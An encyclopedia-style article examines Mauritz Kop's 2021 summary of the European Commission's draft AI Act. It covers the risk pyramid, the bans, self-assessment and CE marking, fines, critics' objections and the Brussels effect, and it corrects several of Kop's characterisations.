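# Mauritz Kop's 2021 article "EU Artificial Intelligence Act: The European Approach to AI"

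## How the article came about: EU policy on AI and Kop's earlier recommendations, 2018 to 2021

*EU Artificial Intelligence Act: The European Approach to AI* (2021) is an 11-page article by Mauritz Kop, a Dutch technology lawyer and fellow at Stanford Law School. It summarises the draft law on artificial intelligence (the 2021 proposal) that the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented on 21 April 2021. The draft was about a hundred pages long without its annexes, and much of the article's appeal is its brevity. Kop set out to list the main points, and he arranged them in a memorable pyramid, in which legal duties grow with the risk of an AI application. The EU adopted a much altered version of the law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act) and amended it in July 2026. Kop uses "the Artificial Intelligence Act" to mean the 2021 proposal.

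The article is dated 21 September 2021 and appeared in issue 2/2021 of *Transatlantic Antitrust and IPR Developments* (IPR stands for intellectual property rights). Stanford Law School's page for the article gives 1 October 2021 as the publication date. The article appeared on SSRN, an online archive where legal scholars and social scientists share papers, on 18 November. The SSRN entry was last revised on 1 February 2025, six months after the AI Act entered into force, but its abstract still describes a proposed framework. Kop also announced the article on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online platform for discussing AI policy, and posted a slightly longer summary on his own blog.

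Stanford's catalogue lists the piece as a journal article, though the venue is closer to a newsletter. It is published by the Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum, a joint initiative of the law schools of Stanford and the University of Vienna. *Transatlantic Antitrust and IPR Developments* (2020), by Atkinson, Zasheva and colleagues, is labelled "Bimonthly Newsletter" on its cover, although this second issue of 2020 came out in mid-November. Its twelve contributors, most of them fellows of the forum, covered topics including a European ruling on Vivendi's stake in the broadcaster Mediaset, an American copyright case over the musical *Jersey Boys*, and contact-tracing apps. Most entries were a few pages long, but one by Kop on the law of quantum technology ran to about 25. Such a newsletter is better suited to a prompt account of a new legal text than to a long argument with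 the text's critics.

Kop practised intellectual property law at AIRecht, a technology consultancy in Amsterdam, and had been a fellow of the forum since 2019. He wrote about AI regulation and rights in training data. In September 2020 he sent the Commission advice on the planned law on behalf of the Dutch AI Coalition, of which he was a member. A year later, in the article, he described one of the draft's central provisions as "in line with my recommendations". The significance of that remark depends on what the Commission had already decided when he gave his advice.

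### The Commission's steps towards a law

The phrase "European approach" in Kop's subtitle was more than three years old when he used it. In April 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration promising a collective response to AI. On 25 April the European Commission followed with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a communication, which is a policy paper without legal force. The phrase appeared in the title of the accompanying questions and answers, *A European approach for Artificial Intelligence, the way forward* (2018). At least as a political demand, the phrase predates these documents. In the Commission's news item of the following day, *Artificial intelligence* (2018), officials presented the measures as a reply to European leaders, who had called for "a European approach on AI".

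At this stage the label covered much more than regulation. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) lists the communication's three priorities: to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity; to prepare workers, schools and social protection for the changes AI would bring; and to ensure an appropriate legal and ethical framework in line with the EU's values.

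Work on the third priority began with ethics. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, whose *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared in April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It complies with the law, it respects ethical principles and values, and it works reliably enough, technically and in its social setting, not to cause harm by accident. The group turned this into seven requirements:

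- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were not binding. They mostly did not cover the first component, lawfulness, because the experts were writing about what developers should do beyond obeying existing law. Kop's 2021 paraphrase blurs the definition slightly. He writes that AI must be "legally, ethically and technically robust", which makes robustness the single aim and treats law and ethics as kinds of robustness. Under the expert group's definition, a robust system could still be unlawful or unethical.

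The move from advice to binding rules came with the White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document titled *On Artificial Intelligence – A European approach to excellence and trust*. In it, the Commission set out two aims, an "ecosystem of excellence" (research, investment and skills) and an "ecosystem of trust" (rules). According to the Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, the case for rules was that AI may cause harms that existing law on consumer protection, product safety and liability does not adequately cover. The Commission outlined a system in which high-risk applications would have to meet mandatory requirements and be checked before sale, as part of the checks that many products already undergo in the EU.

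The Commission then published an inception impact assessment, a short paper that announces a planned law, sets out options and invites comment. Agence Europe (2020), a Brussels news service, reported its publication on 23 July 2020 with four options, ranging from no change to binding criteria for every AI application. Comments closed on 10 September.

The draft law followed on 21 April 2021. A European Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes it as the first attempt at a horizontal law on AI, meaning one set of rules for all industries. With it, the European Commission published an updated plan for joint action with the member states and a covering paper, *Communication on Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose title again used the phrase "European approach". Kop's subtitle is therefore the Commission's own name for its policy, which he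 adopted five months after its latest official use.

### How EU product-safety law works

Kop calls the 2021 proposal a "product safety framework", a term with a fairly exact meaning in EU law. Since 1985, the EU has regulated many goods, including toys, machinery, lifts and medical devices, by setting out in law what a product must achieve and leaving most of the engineering to standards bodies and manufacturers.

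For example, the law requires that a toy for children under three and its detachable parts be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement, which sets the result but not how to measure it. At the Commission's request, a European standards body then writes a harmonised standard with the detail, in this case a test cylinder about 32 millimetres across into which no part may fit completely. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but a product that does has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must treat it as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show a defect. A manufacturer who takes another route must demonstrate that the toy meets the legal requirement, which usually costs more.

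A product must undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The manufacturer tests the product against the requirements and compiles a technical file that the authorities can ask to inspect. The manufacturer can do this alone for many goods, but for others, typically those that are more dangerous or have no suitable standard, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to carry out such assessments. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, takes legal responsibility for it, and puts the CE marking on the product. The product can then be sold throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and no member state may impose its own tests on the same points. National market surveillance authorities look for unsafe goods already on sale and can order them off the shelves.

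Kop writes in 2021 that compliant AI products "receive" the CE marking, which he likens to a safety certification. The comparison is right about the marking's effect, since it gives a product access to the market, but it also suggests that an outside examiner checked the product, which may not have happened. No public office awards the marking. Some products carry it after a thorough outside inspection and others on the strength of the manufacturer's own declaration and documentation, and a buyer cannot always tell which.

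Lawmakers like drafting statutes this way because engineers can revise a standard without a new vote in Parliament, so the statute stays current for longer. But it also means that standards bodies, in which industry has a strong voice, decide much of what "safe enough" means in practice. Few people mind this when the standard is for a test cylinder. The 2021 proposal applied the same method to high-risk AI systems, where the essential requirements concern matters such as the quality of training data and human oversight, which are much harder to measure.

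### What Kop recommended in 2020

Kop's advice to the Commission is available in two forms. The earlier is a list of twelve points in *NL AIC Feedback to the European Commission's AI Legislative Proposal* (Kop, 2020), which he wrote for the Dutch AI Coalition (NL AIC), an alliance of companies, public bodies and research institutes. The text is dated 10 September 2020, the last day for comments, and also appeared on the Commission platform where he announced his article a year later.

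The second is a working paper for the Stanford-Vienna forum, *Shaping the Law of AI* (2020), in which Kop expanded the advice to 25 recommendations. Stanford dates it 19 October 2020. On his own blog, Kop, in *Shaping the Law of AI* (2020), gives 19 September. On either date the consultation had closed, so although Kop addressed the paper to the Commission as a response to its inception impact assessment, it came too late to count as a formal comment. (He also misdates the White Paper to 2019.)

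The working paper mainly proposes a law in two layers. A core of horizontal rules would protect democracy and fundamental rights in every industry, and each sector would also have its own AI regime, because risks and incentives to innovate differ between sectors such as healthcare and entertainment. Kop also argued that the EU should set global norms for AI, as he believed it had done for privacy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and should work with countries that share its values. He considered how the United States might adopt parts of the European framework, at state or even federal level, and wanted the global rules to apply "both on earth and in space".

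The 2021 article repeats some of this language, as well as the comparison with the GDPR. Kop had urged the EU in 2020 to "lead toward a purposeful destination", and in 2021 he reported that it "leads the world towards a meaningful destination". He was assessing a draft he had hoped for, and his praise partly expresses his satisfaction at getting it.

Three of his recommendations bear most directly on the claim that the draft was in line with them, and the fit is uneven.

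The 2021 proposal is close to Kop's 2020 recommendations on certification. In the third of his twelve points, Kop asked that AI products and services, wherever their makers are based, meet EU benchmarks and the associated technical standards before they obtain a CE marking and enter the European market. He had this recommendation in mind in 2021 when he wrote that Article 49 of the draft requires high-risk systems to "comply with EU benchmarks" before they get the mark. However, the 2020 text covers AI and data-driven products in general, while the 2021 proposal reserved the procedure for high-risk systems.

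The 2021 proposal matched Kop's tenth point less closely. There he saw an important role, alongside regulation, for harmonised AI impact assessments that would combine technical, legal and ethical standards. His models were a Dutch impact assessment with a code of conduct, the expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI, and recommendations from the Council of Europe. He added that self-regulation alone would never be enough, because companies lack a government's incentives to promote the public good. The proposal encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for systems below the high-risk level, but it imposed no general duty to carry out the kind of impact assessment he described.

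In his fifth point, Kop called for "sector-specific AI regimes", and these remained in the working paper as its second layer. The Commission delivered only the first layer. Existing sectoral law stayed in force alongside the new rules, and the Commission promised in its 2021 impact assessment to revise the safety legislation for particular products separately, but these measures fall short of a distinct AI regime for each industry. Other points on Kop's list, such as a general right to process data for machine learning, or prizes and subsidies for better datasets, have no counterpart in the draft.

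According to a later Stanford Law School biography, Kop provided policy recommendations to the Commission while the AI Act was in the making. The twelve points support this, and nobody disputes that he gave advice, but this does not show that the Commission acted on it. Evidence of that could be, for example, a citation in the preparatory documents, or a provision that appears in both the draft and Kop's text but not in the Commission's earlier plans.

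The CE marking provision, which he singles out, does not pass that test. Seven months before he wrote to the Commission, the White Paper had already proposed checking high-risk AI before sale and had tied the check to the existing system for products, in which the CE marking is normally the last step. When he supported rules graded by risk, he was likewise endorsing one of the Commission's own options, the fourth, and quoting its wording. Many others also advised the Commission, which counted 1,215 contributions to its consultation on the White Paper alone. On the day Kop's twelve points appeared, SHERPA (2020), a research project on the ethics of AI, also told the Commission that the EU needed a mandatory framework.

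The evidence shows that Kop's recommendations and EU policy agreed, and that on certification Kop was agreeing with a plan that had already been proposed. His phrase "in line with my recommendations" is accurate if read strictly, as describing only agreement, but a reader who does not know the White Paper could easily read more into it.

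## What the article says about the draft law: risk levels, bans and conformity assessment

Kop's summary on Stanford's page for *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft of 85 articles in fewer than a thousand words. The comparison below is based on that summary, so a point missing from it may still appear in the 11-page article. The draft's wording comes from the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021).

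### The four risk levels and the pyramid

Kop describes a framework "constructed around a set of 4 risk categories". The European Commission's web page of 21 April 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, also lists four: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The draft law's articles do not number the levels, and the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which opens the draft, distinguishes only three, with "low or minimal risk" as one. Four is still the more useful count, because the duties fall into four groups.

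| Level | Example | Duty under the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A public authority scores citizens' trustworthiness and penalises them in unrelated areas of life | Ban (Article 5) |
| High | An employer uses software to rank job applicants | Requirements, conformity assessment and CE marking before sale (Articles 8 to 51) |
| Limited | A shop puts a chatbot on its website | Disclosure that customers are dealing with an AI system (Article 52) |
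| Minimal | An email service filters spam | No new duty; voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69) |

Kop's summary omits the third row, the duties of disclosure, which were binding. Besides chatbots, these duties covered deepfakes and systems that read people's emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Kop writes that between the extremes the rules range from "soft law impact assessments" with codes of conduct to heavy compliance requirements. The soft-law impact assessments appear in his 2020 recommendations but not in Article 69, whose codes were for applying the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

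The draft's risk levels could also overlap, although a pyramid suggests that each system sits on only one. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would have been high-risk and would also have had to disclose that it was a machine. Live facial recognition fell under the ban when the police used it in the street, and under the high-risk rules in most other settings.

Kop writes that a "lighter legal regime" applies at the bottom of the pyramid, where the risk is negligible. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) agreed that different rules for different risks make sense, but pointed out that the draft harmonised the rules for all AI systems while placing nearly all its duties on a few. Where EU law fully harmonises a field, member states may not add stricter rules of their own, so minimal-risk AI could have been left with almost no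 regulation. On this reading, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of such AI on its market would have had to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties. The position on national rules about the use of AI was less clear, and they thought it uncertain whether France could keep its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms.

Kop gives no source for the name "pyramid of criticality", and the articles of the draft do not contain it. The name most likely comes from an October 2019 opinion by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel of the federal government. The panel proposed a "criticality pyramid" of five levels for algorithmic systems, with no special measures at the bottom, stricter duties at each level above, and a full or partial ban at the top. The European Commission mentioned this scheme in its White Paper of February 2020, so the idea was known in Brussels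 before the draft. The two pyramids are close in name and structure, but Kop may not have taken the term directly from the German report.

### The four bans

On prohibited practices, Kop's summary has one clause: applications with an unacceptable risk "are banned". Article 5 of the draft listed four:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm
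- AI that exploits a group's vulnerability due to age or disability, with the same kind of harm as a result
- scoring of people's trustworthiness by or for public authorities, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unjustified, or that occurs in an unrelated context
- live remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible places, for example by comparing faces on street cameras with a watch list

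The fourth ban had wide exceptions. The police could use live identification to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The member state had to allow this in its own law, and a judge or an independent authority had to approve each use. In an emergency, the police could start before asking for approval.

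Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the other three were narrow as well. The bans on manipulation applied only if someone intended to distort behaviour and an individual was likely to suffer harm. Few vendors would admit to that intention, and much manipulation does its damage gradually, without a single event that a court could identify as the harm. The Commission's examples were an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for too long and a talking doll that encourages a child to do dangerous things. The two scholars found these examples close to fantasy. They added that EU consumer law already prohibited much of what these bans covered.

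The ban on social scoring did not cover private companies, even those that control services people can hardly do without. It was also unclear who would be liable, since a vendor could blame the authority that used the score, and the authority could reply that the score was only one factor in its decision.

The ban on live identification covered use but not sale, so a European firm could still have exported such a system to an oppressive government. It also did not cover the analysis of recorded footage, for instance to identify people after a protest, or live identification for purposes such as crowd control, which data-protection law still governed.

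Most of these objections follow directly from the wording of Article 5 and are hard to dispute. The prediction that the bans on manipulation would have little practical effect was less certain, because much would have depended on how courts read words such as "harm". Kop's clause correctly describes the draft's structure, but a reader could easily think the bans were much broader than they were.

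### A CV-ranking tool, step by step

Rules for high-risk systems made up most of the draft. Under Article 6, a system was high-risk if its intended purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive purposes in eight areas, from education to border control. Employment was one of these areas, and the list included software for screening job applications. The rules would therefore have applied to a company that developed software for ranking CVs and sold it to employers. The draft called such a company the provider and the employer the user. The rules would not have applied to the same language technology if it were sold to sort invoices.

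The provider first had to make the tool meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Kop singles out Article 10, on data. If the company trains its model on past decisions by firms that mostly hired men, the model may learn to favour men. The draft required the company to examine its data for such biases and for gaps. Where strictly necessary for this purpose, it could process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR otherwise restricts. The training, validation and testing data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any real collection of CVs is free of errors, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) softened the requirement, so that the data had to meet it only well enough for the tool's purpose.

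Kop writes that the conformity regime "also applies to" these datasets, "to ensure equitable outcomes". He is right that providers had to check their data before sale, but Article 10 required this only for high-risk systems, and the data received no separate CE marking. Good data also do not guarantee a fair ranking.

The remaining requirements were:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** The provider had to identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life, and to test it before sale against measures fixed in advance.
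- **Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12):** It had to write a technical file and build the tool so that it automatically recorded its operation.
- **Instructions (Article 13):** Employers had to learn how accurate the tool was, how well it worked for the groups of people it would rank, and what could go wrong.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** A recruiter had to be able to understand the tool's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override its ranking.
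- **Accuracy and security (Article 15):** The tool had to be suitably accurate and resist manipulation, for example by an applicant who hides keywords in white text.

The provider of a CV-ranking tool had to complete several steps before selling it. Under Article 43, it carried out the conformity assessment alone, by "internal control", checking its own quality management system, technical file and monitoring plan against the requirements or a harmonised standard. It then signed the declaration of conformity, which it had to keep for ten years. Because the tool was software, the provider put the CE marking on the packaging or the accompanying documents. It also entered the tool in a public EU database.

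After the sale, the provider had to collect data on the tool's performance. It had to report serious incidents, and malfunctions that breached laws protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning of them. If it substantially changed the tool, it had to repeat the assessment, though it could plan some changes in advance for a system that continued to learn.

The employer's duties were much lighter. It had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep any logs it controlled and make sure that any data it entered were relevant. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it strange that the employer had no direct duty of human oversight beyond following those instructions. If the instructions required little, the employer could do little and still comply with this law.

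Kop cites Article 49 as the source of the obligation to meet "EU benchmarks", but that article covered only the CE marking, such as where to put it and when to add a notified body's number. The requirements were in Articles 8 to 15, and the duty to undergo an assessment was in Articles 19 and 43. The wrong citation does not change his general point.

### Self-assessment and the phrase "externally audited"

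Kop's compression causes a more serious problem with high-risk systems, where he writes of "externally audited compliance requirements throughout the life cycle". No outside body would have audited the CV-ranking tool before sale. The same was true of most other Annex III systems, including those for marking exams, assessing asylum claims and helping judges. Biometric identification was the main exception, and even there the provider could choose self-assessment if it applied harmonised standards in full. The Commission hoped to have those standards ready before the law applied. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore concluded that providers might never need the specialised notified bodies that the draft spent several pages on.

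Kop's wording has some justification, because he is describing the far end of a range, and some systems there did face an outside audit. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, counted as high-risk only if the product had to undergo a third-party assessment, and the notified body would also have checked the AI requirements. Where product law let a manufacturer avoid this assessment by following standards, the draft generally allowed the same for the AI. Authorities could also inspect any high-risk system after sale, with full access to its training data and, where necessary, its source code. The Commission could later have extended outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law.

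The phrase therefore suits an AI system that reads medical scans, but it is misleading for systems used in hiring, education and public benefits, where the risk is mainly to people's rights. Kop left it out of the shorter versions of his summary, on SSRN and in his AI Alliance post, which makes both more accurate.

The European Commission justified self-assessment on the grounds that AI was developing quickly, expertise in auditing it was scarce, and notified bodies needed time to build capacity. In the 2020 consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment before sale combined with official checks afterwards. This is a reasonable case for a first version of a law, but self-assessment places a heavy burden on the authorities that carry out the later checks.

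Self-assessment also makes the standard more important, because providers check their own systems against it. Kop does not explain who writes the "EU benchmarks". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the task to go to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies that the draft never mentions, and called them arguably the most important actors under the draft law. These bodies' standards could have determined what counts as representative data or adequate oversight for the CV-ranking tool.

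The two scholars objected that consumer groups rarely have the money or expertise to take part in standard-setting, that most people affected by AI have no experience of standard-setting, and that the European Parliament cannot veto a standard. They also questioned whether the approach was constitutional, since EU case law limits the Commission's freedom to delegate rule-making to private bodies, and standards on fundamental rights would test that limit more severely than standards on products such as trampolines. As an alternative, Article 41 of the draft let the Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards were missing or inadequate, but the Commission had shown no sign of wanting to do so.

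### Sandboxes, the Board and overlapping laws

Kop writes that "legal sandboxes" give developers "breathing room", and in the version on his blog he lists them among the draft's "flexibilities and exceptions". The draft's term was "regulatory sandbox". In a sandbox, a developer could test a system for a limited time before sale, under an agreed plan and the authorities' direct supervision. Small firms and start-ups had priority. But participants remained liable for any harm to others, and the authorities kept all their powers. The clearest legal relief was permission to reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only for projects of substantial public interest in crime prevention, public safety and health, or the environment. The CV-ranking company would not have qualified. Member states did not have to set up a sandbox.

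Kop mistakenly describes the European Artificial Intelligence Board as a "new enforcement body". Under Articles 56 to 58 of the draft, the Board would advise and assist the Commission, which would also chair it. Its members would be the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The Board could issue opinions and share good practice, but it could not investigate companies, order products off the market or impose fines. Those powers lay with the member states. Kop compares the arrangement to oversight under the GDPR, which also has national authorities that meet in a European board. But the GDPR's board can issue binding decisions to settle disputes between those authorities, a power the draft did not give the AI board.

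Kop is right that AI products must also comply with other EU laws, including sectoral rules such as those on machinery and medical devices, the GDPR for personal data, and a separate regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. But his phrase "on top of" does not convey that the draft also tried to limit duplication. The maker of an AI-based medical device would have gone through one assessment, with one technical file and one declaration, to cover both sets of rules. The draft's requirements did not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Commission only had to take those requirements into account when it later wrote rules for those sectors.

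The draft law overlapped mainly with the GDPR for the CV-ranking tool. The employer still needed a legal ground for processing applicants' data. If the GDPR required a data protection impact assessment, the employer had to prepare it using the provider's instructions.

### The three levels of fine

Kop gives the maximum fine as "6% of global turnover, or 30 million euros for private entities". These figures are correct for the highest of the three levels of fines in Article 71. At each level, the maximum for a company was a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever was higher. The last column shows the maximum for a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros.

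| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum at €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice, or a breach of the data requirements in Article 10 | €30 million | 6% | €120 million |
| Any other breach of the draft's requirements or obligations | €20 million | 4% | €80 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies | €10 million | 2% | €40 million |

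If the CV-ranking company were this large and had neglected its training data, it would have risked a fine of up to 120 million euros, the same maximum as for a prohibited practice. The maximum for poor human oversight would have been 80 million. In the highest tier of fines, the percentage of turnover exceeded the fixed sum of 30 million only for companies with a turnover above 500 million. A start-up with a turnover of 5 million therefore faced the same maximum fine as a company with a turnover of 500 million, although the authorities had to consider a small provider's economic viability.

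Kop joins the two figures with "or" without saying which applies. He also ties the fixed sum to private entities, but the draft limited the percentage, not the fixed sum, to companies. Each member state could decide whether to fine its own public bodies, and how much.

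## The claim that Europe has its own approach to AI

Towards the end of *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Kop argues that the draft law builds democratic and "Humanist" values into technology. He also says that American and Chinese companies will have to meet European standards to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers, and that the EU is leading the world, as it did with the GDPR.

The Commission had spoken of a "European approach" since 2018, partly for competitive reasons. Smuha and Yeung recount in *The European Union's AI Act* that many observers then saw the US and China as well ahead in AI, while public distrust of technology companies was growing. The Commission responded to both problems by promoting a European brand of AI, a "third way" between state control in China and a largely hands-off policy in the US. Both scholars had inside knowledge of this policy, Yeung as a member of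 the expert group that wrote the ethics guidelines and Smuha as the group's coordinator until July 2019.

The values are less distinctively European than the label suggests. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) examines 13 documents on AI from the EU and other international bodies. They include a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and a November 2021 UNESCO recommendation that 193 countries signed. Both contain much the same principles as the EU's guidelines, such as transparency, fairness and accountability. But neither is binding, and the AI Act is the only regulation among the 13. The EU was distinctive in its readiness to enforce principles that many other governments had also endorsed.

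### Trustworthy AI by design

Kop uses "trustworthy AI by design" to mean that developers should take account of law and ethics "from the first line of code". Teams from several disciplines would use impact assessments, conformity assessments and codes of conduct to test and monitor their systems. He thinks everything depends on auditing systems before sale and throughout their use. In the blog version of *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Kop concedes that the draft has to balance democratic, economic and social values, "which means that trade-offs have to be made", but he does not discuss which value should give way.

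The CV-ranking tool illustrates the strong case for this idea. An applicant whom a biased tool puts at the bottom of the list usually never learns why, and so can hardly sue. A successful lawsuit compensates only one person, perhaps years later, after the tool has sorted thousands of others. Requiring the developer to look for bias before selling the tool can protect all of them. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also see the AI Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but consider its enforceability and democratic legitimacy open questions.

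Other laws also make it easier to defend the AI Act's focus on prevention. Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that people in the EU already have rights and means of redress under the GDPR, consumer law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. The AI Act can therefore rely on those laws for some rights and remedies.

All this supports a check before sale, but the protection depends on what the check covers and who carries it out. The main critics write about the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Smuha and Yeung find that the Act kept the flaws in the 2021 proposal's enforcement system, so most of their objections also apply to the draft Kop described.

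### Whether a product-safety law can protect fundamental rights

Smuha and Yeung object most strongly to the discretion the Act gives providers. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make sure that any remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is "acceptable". The provider judges this for its own product, and the people who bear the risk, such as job applicants, might well disagree. Another clause of Article 9 could be read as letting the provider ignore any risk that better design or information cannot reduce. Smuha and Yeung acknowledge a stricter reading, under which the provider could not sell the system if such risks were unacceptable.

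They also observe that most of the other requirements concern whether a system works reliably and as described. Reliability helps, but software that monitors employees' private messages may violate their rights because it works reliably.

Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements concrete, but the two scholars doubt that they suit questions of fundamental rights. Engineers can measure the danger from a chemical or a machine. To decide whether an employer may read its staff's messages, a court has to ask what the employer wants to achieve, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the intrusion is justified in a democratic society. The answer can differ between workplaces, yet the rules of the standards body CENELEC call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". Few engineers who write standards are trained in human rights law. When the expert group tested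 its checklist for trustworthy AI, most respondents did not understand why they had to consider fundamental rights.

This objection is strongest for rights such as privacy, which courts weigh against other interests. It is weaker for discrimination, because a provider can measure some of it, for example by comparing how often the CV-ranking tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. Even then, how large a difference is too large is a legal question.

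As evidence on self-assessment, Smuha and Yeung cite a study by Larson and Jordan, which found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers largely certify their own toys, than in the US, which requires independent testing. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of recalls also depends on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys.

Their second example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. A German notified body had certified the implants, but it had to audit only the company's quality management system, not inspect the implants. The case is therefore also evidence against relying on the kind of outside audits Kop had in mind. Where the AI Act provides for a notified body, that body also mainly examines the provider's quality management and technical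 documentation, though it can ask for more.

Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" because it is hard on the outside and soft on the inside. It binds companies directly and exposes them to large fines, but many of its actual requirements depend on technical standards. If those standards turn out vague or weak, a company could comply with the law without doing much to protect anyone's rights.

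Kaminski and Selbst also give reasons why the Act's reliance on standards may protect rights better than this suggests. European standards bodies work under more public control than American ones. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and ordered the Commission to disclose four of them. The Commission can also reject a standard that neglects fundamental rights. But Kaminski and Selbst do not expect it to defend rights as firmly as the Court, which has twice struck down Commission decisions on transfers of personal data to the US.

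Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, calls the EU's approach "rights-driven", and the courts do have to interpret the AI Act in line with the Charter. A provider's decision about which risks are acceptable is therefore not final. But it is difficult to get a case before a judge. The 2021 proposal gave the people affected by AI no rights of their own. The AI Act added a right to complain to an authority and a limited right to an explanation of certain decisions. A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether this right to an explanation covers automatically generated phone bills.

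A product-safety law can prevent some violations of rights, especially those that a developer can detect by testing, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether anyone should use a system at all. Europeans still depend mainly on the Act's bans, other laws and the courts for that decision, so Kop claims too much when he treats the CE marking as proof that a product meets high ethical standards.

### The reach of the law and the Brussels effect

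Kop's claim about market access is correct for sales in the EU. The 2021 proposal applied to any provider that placed a system on the EU market, wherever it was based, and to foreign providers and users if the system's output was used in the EU. The rules would have covered a Californian company that ranked job applicants for a Paris employer, even if the system ran on a server in Nevada. The AI Act kept this reach, and American critics complain about it. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that the burden falls heavily on US companies because they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI.

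The claim that European rules will shape AI elsewhere goes a step further. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this phenomenon the Brussels effect, and it takes two forms. The effect is *de facto* if the Californian company sells the EU-compliant tool in Chicago too because that is cheaper, although no American law requires it. The effect is *de jure* if a foreign legislature passes a law modelled on the EU's.

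Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed early forecast for the draft in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect, but only for parts of the draft. Companies would be more likely to sell one version worldwide if the EU market was too valuable to abandon, if customers would accept the extra cost of compliance, and if a second version was expensive. A second version is expensive when a rule affects an early design choice, because the developer has to maintain two separate products from that point on.

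| Part of the 2021 proposal | Forecast of *de facto* spread | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk: medical devices, some tools for managing workers, some legal software | Particularly likely | International companies sell similar products in many countries |
| High-risk: credit scoring, many government systems | Less likely | Markets are more regional |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and AI-generated content | Modest chance | Removing the labels elsewhere could look dishonest |
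| Bans | Small chance | They might change the design of recommender systems or influence norms abroad |

They estimated that high-risk systems make up only 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the requirements for these systems most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and security. They did not include data quality or human oversight, although Kop had linked the "equitable outcomes" he hoped for to checks on data.

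Siegmann and Anderljung expected some governments to copy the law because they thought it good, because the EU promoted it in international bodies, or because a compatible law would ease trade. They thought China, which had often borrowed from EU law, was more likely to copy it than the US was. But they doubted that China would protect individuals against the state's use of AI.

### What had happened by late 2026

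The central part of the forecast remains untested because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Companies have so far had little reason to redesign these systems for Europe, let alone for the rest of the world.

After Kop wrote, the EU added rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which more than a thousand participants helped prepare. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the model companies lobbied hard and had privileged access to drafts, and several American firms signalled that they would not sign. After the Commission approved the code in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

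The signatures are some evidence of a *de facto* effect, since a developer that tests a model for Europe has usually tested the model it sells everywhere. They don't prove one, because several signatories already ran such tests. A company can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from developers based in the EU. Much of the pressure on foreign companies has also come from existing law. CERRE's *Regulate to compete* notes that concern about the practices of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek came primarily from national authorities enforcing the GDPR.

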